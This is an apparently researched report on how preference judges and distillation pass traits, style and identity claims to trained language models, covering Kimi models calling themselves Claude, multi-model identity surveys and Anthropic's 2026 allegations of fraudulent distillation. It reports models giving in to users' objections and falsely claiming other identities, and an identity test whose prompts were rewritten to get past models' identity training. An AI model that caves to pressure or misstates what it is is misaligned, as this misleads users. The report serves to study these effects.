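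To find the source of the increase, the team trained separate policies on the two main parts of the data. GPT-4.1's verdicts alone produced less than half of the increase. The other part pairs preferred answers by Qwen3 32B with rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B, and it produced slightly more than the whole increase. When the team reversed the labels in that part, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the starting model's 12%.

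The pairs contained almost no examples of a model giving in to objections. The policies seem to have picked up this behaviour from the difference between the two models that wrote the pairs, since Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. In 15 policies trained on pairs by other combinations of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the policies' behaviour. The policy trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts fitted the same pattern once the team averaged the rates of the models whose answers GPT-4.1 had preferred and rejected.

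A judge can therefore pass on a trait of the models whose responses it prefers, whether or not the judge has that trait itself. If style works the same way, a policy trained on GPT-4.1's choices might move toward the strongest open models in the pool rather than toward GPT-4.1. However, this experiment tested a behaviour, not style, and the team didn't measure how readily GPT-4.1 itself gives in.

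The published versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr show that the stages of training can affect style differently. Zephyr's stories became 24.9% less surprising per token to an unrelated base model after supervised fine-tuning, and were still 24.0% less surprising after DPO. The figures for OLMo-2 were 9.2% and 7.0%. Nearly all the increase in general predictability therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text. But when Nik Khah and Bahreini measured surprise with each family's own final model, it continued to fall during DPO, so preference training did change the writing. They didn't compare the stories with prose from the models that had labelled the preferences, so we don't know whether the writing moved toward the judges' style or away from it.

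### What an outsider can conclude

For someone who has only a released model, even a strong resemblance to an alleged judge's style is weak evidence about which judge trained it. In the worked example, policy A's margin toward judge A was 0.35 and policy B's was 0.30. Suppose these are averages over many seeds and individual policies vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.05. A margin of 0.35 is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a policy trained by judge A as for one trained by judge B. An outsider with no prior reason to favour either judge should put the probability of judge A at about 62%. Even that figure assumes that there are no other possible judges and that the outsider knows what policies trained by each judge look like.

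A low margin is no better as evidence that a model was not the judge. The alleged judge may reward a style unlike its own, or later training may have masked its influence. Testing the alleged judge's preferences directly may reveal more, although other judges may have the same preferences.

When the starting model is also public, the outsider can measure how far the policy drifted toward the judge during training. If the preference data is public too, the outsider can run the missing comparison by having another judge label the same answers and training new policies on each set of labels. A small research group could do this. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 took 10 hours of DPO training on eight H100 processors, using about 271,000 pairs. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training on 10,000 pairs would take about three processor-hours, and training eight pairs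 of policies would take about 50. Because Tülu 3 learned so much from GPT-4o's text, the two judges should come from families other than GPT-4o's, and the pool should exclude answers from models in the judges' families.

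## Models that claim to be another model

Some models name another model when someone asks who they are. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes answers that it is Claude and that Anthropic made it. An identity claim, meaning a model's statement about its own name or maker, can be evidence that the named model was used in training, but it can have many other causes. It is especially poor evidence that the named model acted as a judge.

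A language model can't look up its own name, so it gives whichever name its training and the current conversation make probable. Developers can put the right name in the training data or the system prompt. If they do neither, or do it only in some languages, the model tends to identify itself the way AI assistants in its training data do.

### Wrong names in 190 models

If a model gives the same wrong name nearly every time it misidentifies itself, this suggests that its training tied the role of assistant to one model. If the wrong name keeps changing, the model has probably not learned any name well. If it accepts a wrong name only when the question supplies one, as in "Are you Qwen?", it may just be agreeing with the user.

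A 2026 survey checked 190 models for all of these. The researcher asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and with no system prompt, which gave 320 answers per model. Some companies that run models for customers add hidden instructions, so the researcher first sent one-word messages and counted the tokens that the model received. The researcher excluded providers whose counts were well above the expected number, because this showed that they had added text.

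About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. With 320 answers this is a low bar, since a model that errs in only 0.3% of its answers has a 62% chance of doing so at least once. The median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers. Across all models the figure was about 8%, so a minority of models must have produced most of the wrong names. The patterns differed a good deal:

| Models | Wrong names |
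|---|---|
| Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 | Claude in about 95% to 100% of the wrong answers |
| OLMo Instruct models | Consistently ChatGPT |
| Perceptron Mk1 | Wrong in 88% of answers, with more than a dozen names and none making up half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong only in Chinese |
| Qwen2.5 models | Often wrong in Korean, Russian and Spanish, never in Chinese |

The Kimi figures are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. In an earlier survey of 102 models, which used similar questions in English and Chinese, Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name 39% of the time overall.

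The researcher also asked each model whether it was each of ten well-known models, leaving out its own family. Three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, served as controls. If a model accepts "Cobalt" as readily as "Claude", its acceptance of "Claude" isn't evidence of a specific link to Claude. More models accepted Qwen than any other name, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. Agreeableness alone would not produce such differences between real names, but they may reflect how often each name appears in recent text about assistants. They also don't show which models were used to train others.

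Persistent questioning draws out many more wrong names. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) had one language model interview 16 others. The interviewer put the identity question inside a puzzle, a story or an unrelated request, and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model avoided answering. Another model judged from each conversation whether the interviewed model had claimed a false identity. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% across the models. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest share, which rose to 96% when hedged and role-played claims were included. Most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as the maker.

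These rates are hard to compare with the survey's, because a model playing along with a story may name a false maker as part of it. Krishna and Jain also based all their figures on the judge's verdicts, though a manual check of some verdicts showed that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

Krishna and Jain's most useful result is that the rate of direct false claims fell between successive versions of the same model, from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their identity, but didn't test this and describe their results as only correlational. If they're right, the rate depends heavily on how thoroughly a developer has taught a model its name. A new version could have learned from just as much of another model's text as the old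 one and still rarely claim to be that model.

### From the name to the teacher

Suppose a model says that it is J. To conclude that J's verdicts trained it, one has to accept four things:

1. The model under test gave the answer, and nobody had told it to use that name.
2. It learned the name in training, and was not guessing or playing a role.
3. It learned to call itself J from J's own output, not from what other people have written about J.
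4. J influenced it as a judge, not as an author.

A system prompt can easily make a model claim to be another model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study from July 2026, reports tests in which a one-line system prompt told each of seven models that it was some other model. In 29 of 38 combinations, the model gave the assigned name in at least 90% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in all ten runs when the prompt told it to. A hidden prompt can therefore make a model give the same wrong name every time, for reasons unrelated to its training.

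Leaving out the system prompt can also change which name a model gives. *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026) summarises answers that Moonshot's staff gave on Reddit in January 2026. They said that Kimi K2.5 would very probably call itself Kimi if given a suitable system prompt, but that without one its answer reflected its pretraining text rather than a choice by its developers. The model's published description, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), records that Moonshot removed the default system prompt on 29 January because it might confuse users. Anyone who ran the model after that without writing a system prompt was testing it in the condition where, by Moonshot's account, it was least likely to call itself Kimi.

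The answer may also come from a different model. Some resellers advertise one model and pass requests to a cheaper one. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* describes Chinese users' reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had called itself Qwen. One user first suspected such a reseller, but then got the same answer through Anthropic's official interface. In the survey of 190 models, Opus 4.8 also gave wrong names when reached through Anthropic directly, at about the same rate as through Amazon's cloud service and OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. The rate was significantly higher through Google's cloud service, so the way a provider runs a model may also affect the answer.

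Occasionally, a model that claims to be another model was built from it. The coding company Cursor sells a model called Composer 2. After reports that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor had continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining and then applied a lot of reinforcement learning. If Composer 2 called itself Kimi, its starting parameters would probably explain this without any influence from a teacher or judge.

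The second point, that the model learned the name in training, is more certain when the model gives the same name across runs and in response to plain questions. Even then, the name can depend on the language. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while the Qwen2.5 models, which come from a Chinese company, gave them in several languages but never in Chinese. This is plausibly because developers teach a model its name mainly in the languages they care most about. In other languages, the model would then rely more on how assistants introduce themselves in ordinary text, and in Chinese text many of those assistants are Qwen or DeepSeek.

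If Kimi's answers proved that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, Opus 4.8's answers would prove that Anthropic trained on Qwen's. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* attributes Opus 4.8's answers to training data that contain other models' names, sensitivity to the wording of the question and possibly rerouted requests. It also counts the inconsistency of the answers as evidence against distillation. That argument is less convincing, because a model picks its words partly at random and could give a name it had learned from a teacher in some runs and not others.

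### Text about Claude and text by Claude

The third point is the hardest to check because the web contains many discussions of ChatGPT and Claude, as well as long conversations that people have posted in which these models introduce themselves. A developer who collects web pages will pick up some of this text without sending a request to either model.

Moonshot's staff gave this kind of explanation for Kimi K2.5. They had increased the share of recent coding material from the internet in the model's pretraining data, and the name Claude seemed to be more common in that material. This is plausible, because programmers write a lot about the AI tools they use. But the two earlier Kimi K2 models in the survey also named Claude in nearly all their wrong answers, and the explanation applies to them only if their training data was similarly weighted toward such material.

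They also pointed out that K2.5 beat Claude on many benchmarks. That is weak evidence that K2.5 didn't learn from Claude's text, since a model can learn from a teacher's text and then outperform the teacher through other training.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Kimi K3, a later model in the series, by writing the beginning of an answer and letting the model continue. K3 completed some of these answers with identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Claude models don't describe themselves this way, so K3 probably didn't learn the identifiers from ordinary conversations with Claude. Stored records of requests to Claude would contain them, and large-scale distillation could produce such records. However, programs that use Claude also contain the identifiers, and many of these programs are public. The finding therefore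 fits both Moonshot's account of coding data and the suspicion of distillation, though K3 would still have had to learn to apply the identifiers to itself.

iFlytek, a Chinese company, denied that its model Spark, whose output had named OpenAI as its developer, was a relabelled ChatGPT. It blamed web data that many developers use. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) then questioned 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and found that seven (26%), no longer including Spark, made false statements about their identity. For those they could test further, they compared how often the model and the one it had claimed to be used different parts of speech. The frequencies differed, and they concluded that the false claims were hallucinations and that no model had copied another.

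The comparison supports only part of that conclusion. Output that differs from ChatGPT's is good evidence that a model isn't ChatGPT under another label, but it doesn't show that the model never trained on ChatGPT's text. Modarres and colleagues found that a student model can remain easy to tell apart from its teacher. The word "hallucination" describes the false answer but doesn't explain why the model gave one name and not another.

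### How verdicts could spread a name

If J did influence the policy, the policy's use of J's name is mainly evidence for the text route, in which the policy trains on J's answers. Those answers can include sentences such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", which the policy learns to reproduce. Only a few examples may remain in the training data, because a developer can find and delete or replace the name with a simple search. A policy could train on millions of words by Claude without ever calling itself Claude.

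A judge's verdicts don't contain a name, so they can spread one only if the policy already produces it. Suppose the policy at the start calls itself Claude in 2% of its answers when users ask who it is. The judge is Claude, and its instructions ask whether each answer is correct but don't give the policy's real name. The judge might then mark "I'm Claude" as correct because it takes Claude to be its own name. Lehr and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the models they tested, which favoured whichever name they had been given.

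Say the judge gives a score of 1 to answers with the name Claude and 0 to the rest. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning, with a penalty of β = 0.25, the odds of the name are multiplied by exp(1/0.25), or about 55:

starting odds = 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020

new odds ≈ 0.020 × 55 ≈ 1.1, a share of about 53%

Training can turn a rare mistake, such as the model calling itself "Claude", into its usual answer, but only if some training prompts ask about identity and the judge hasn't been told the model's correct name. A developer who includes such prompts will probably tell the judge the name, and training will then make the model call itself "Claude" less often.

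The verdicts might also indirectly make the policy more likely to use Claude's name, by making its style more like Claude's, since that style and the name often occur together in web text. None of the experiments on verdicts alone tested this.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model's claim to be J should change an investigator's view of how it was trained. In the example, the model often calls itself J in answer to plain questions, and the investigator has ruled out hidden prompts and rerouted requests. The model may have trained on J's text, perhaps with J's verdicts as well; on J's verdicts alone; or on neither. The likelihood in the table is the probability that a model with a given training history would make the claim. The probability of each history after the claim is its probability before the claim times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all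 three histories.

| History | Probability before the claim | Likelihood of the claim | Product | Probability after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J's text | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 82% |
| J's verdicts alone | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 10% |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 8% |

The claim is strong evidence for the text route here, but it is little help in distinguishing verdicts alone from no link at all. The odds between those two histories were even before the claim and are only 6 to 5 after it.

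A model's claim to be J can be evidence against the hypothesis that J influenced it through verdicts alone. Suppose the investigator had good reason to think that J served only as a judge, and started with probabilities of 10% that the model was trained on J's text, 30% that it was influenced by J's verdicts alone, and 60% for neither. After the claim, these become about 51%, 18% and 31%. The probability of verdicts alone falls because training on J's text better explains why the model uses J's name.

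A model that gives its own name provides much weaker evidence. With equal starting probabilities and the same likelihoods, the absence of the claim to be J lowers the probability of the text route only from 33% to about 21%. The drop should be even smaller if the developer has carefully removed J's name from the training data.

Estimating the real likelihoods requires models whose training is known. OLMo 3's developer has published its training data, but the data include both text and verdicts from OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether the text or the verdicts explain why OLMo models often answer "ChatGPT". Researchers running the crossed test could provide better evidence by also measuring how likely the model is to give each judge's name before and after training.

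### Identity and similarity on the same models

If models pick up both a teacher model's name and its style from text the teacher wrote, then models that often claim to be the teacher should also write more like it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, collected the data needed to check this, though they set out to estimate how much models had learned from one another.

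The identity test started with 50 questions about a model's makers, location and technology. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past the model's training about its identity, keeping the versions that worked best. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the facts. The strict score counts only answers in which the model claimed to be another known model or the product of another company. The researchers checked samples of GPT-4o mini's verdicts by hand and agreed with nearly all of them.

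For the similarity test, a language model compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's and rated them from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar), taking account of style, logic and content. The prompts covered general requests, mathematics and real users' conversations. These are the results for four models with published figures on both tests:

| Model | False identity, strict score | Similarity to GPT-4o |
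|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 25% | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0% | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 4.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8% | 3.63 |

The two Qwen models are almost equally similar to GPT-4o, yet one gave a false identity in a quarter of the attempts and the other never did. Llama was much less similar to GPT-4o than Qwen2.5 72B was, but it gave false identities more often. The tests agree better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao, which gave almost no false identities and had low similarity scores (3.74 and 3.72).

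Phi-4 is a useful check because Microsoft openly trained it on a lot of GPT-written text. On the mathematics prompts it scored 4.40 for similarity, higher than an earlier version of GPT-4o, which scored 4.31. In the identity test, however, most of its answers named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues think that Microsoft had deliberately curated the data about identity. A test that relied only on names would have underestimated the influence of GPT's text on Phi-4.

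The tests suggest different teachers for Qwen-Max. About 32% of its strict false claims involved Claude, and some of its replies used wording strikingly close to Claude's. But its high similarity score is for GPT-4o, and Claude was one of the models least similar to GPT-4o, so the score doesn't support a link with Claude. Comparing Qwen-Max's answers directly with Claude's would be the natural way to test for that link.

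Lee and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants built from them. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B gave a false identity in 21% of attempts, against 0% for the assistant. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 29% and 8%. The team describes the base models as more distilled, but an assistant has been through all of its base model's training, so it can't have trained on less text from other models than the base model did. The later training evidently taught the assistant what to call itself, and a low score on the identity test may show only that it learned this.

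There is stronger evidence that the similarity test reflects training on another model's answers. When the team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass through the data to 4.22 after the third. The model had trained on these same prompts, so the increase might be smaller on new ones. The score also measures content as well as style.

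Kimi K3 is a more recent case of a model whose claimed name doesn't match its writing style. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July 2026, with no system prompt. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model that users had seen claim to be Claude, gave its own name in all ten. The study also counted a few expressions in the models' answers to situations that rewarded lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically opened an honest reply with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you". The table shows the percentage of answers with each feature, including results with a system prompt that identified K3 or GLM as Claude.

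| Feature | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | K3 | K3 told it is Claude | GLM | GLM told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty phrase with "with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| "Genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 48 | 28 | 69 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 61 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 54 | 93 |

K3 often gave Claude's name but used Claude's honesty phrase about an eighth as often as Sonnet did, and its use of dashes was close to GPT-5.2's. GLM gave its own name but could write somewhat like Claude when told to. It also exaggerated, using "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Sonnet. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of how Claude talks, possibly from Claude's text or from other people's imitations.

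The researchers chose these expressions by hand and call the analysis exploratory. Sonnet 4.6 may also be the wrong comparison. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the reason for K3's abilities, though far from all of it, and suspects that the main source was a different model, Claude Fable.

K3 also stopped claiming to be Claude. When the researchers tested the same service again on 20 July, K3 gave its own name in all ten answers to the direct question and never called itself Claude in 40 further runs. They suspect Moonshot had changed something on its servers. An investigator who started three days later would have missed the claims, although the model's earlier training could hardly have changed.

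### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

Outsiders have to infer a teacher from a model's behaviour, but the company that runs the teacher can look at its own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave these details:

| Company | Exchanges | What the company allegedly sought |
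|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

The statement describes Claude as a grader only in the case of DeepSeek, saying that rubric-based tasks made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek trained a policy on the resulting scores, that would be an example of the verdict route, with a competitor's commercial model as the judge.

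However, Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could lead to a given answer, which would give the policy text to imitate. The statement doesn't specify how many of the 150,000 exchanges were gradings or which DeepSeek models trained on the results. If one policy received both the scores and the reasoning, any resemblance to Claude could have come from either. For Moonshot and MiniMax, the alleged purposes fit training on Claude's text better than training on its scores. Anthropic says that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and doesn't mention grading by Claude for either company.

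Even a relatively small number of gradings could support a real training run. If each of the 150,000 exchanges scored one answer, and the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the exchanges would cover 18,750 prompts. This is an upper limit, since DeepSeek allegedly used some of the exchanges for other purposes.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. For DeepSeek, it also cites shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says it traced accounts to particular researchers. None of this evidence depends on what the Chinese models call themselves or how they write. Such records can show that someone used Claude as a grader much better than a model's answers can, because they contain the requests themselves. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so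 outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the statement to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

Moonshot explained why Kimi K2.5 calls itself Claude about a month before these accusations. It was responding to users' suspicions on Reddit, and its explanation doesn't cover the accounts and requests that Anthropic later described. People also disagree about how serious the alleged conduct would be. Lichtenberg (2026), who covered the accusations for *Fortune*, described them as part of a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used when a company applies it to its own models.

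The names that DeepSeek's models give themselves can't settle whether Claude graded their answers. In a shorter version of Krishna and Jain's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a false identity in about half of the conversations, but it named a range of companies rather than consistently naming Anthropic. That wouldn't be surprising even if Claude did grade the answers, as alleged, because a model that receives only Claude's scores during training isn't shown Claude's name.
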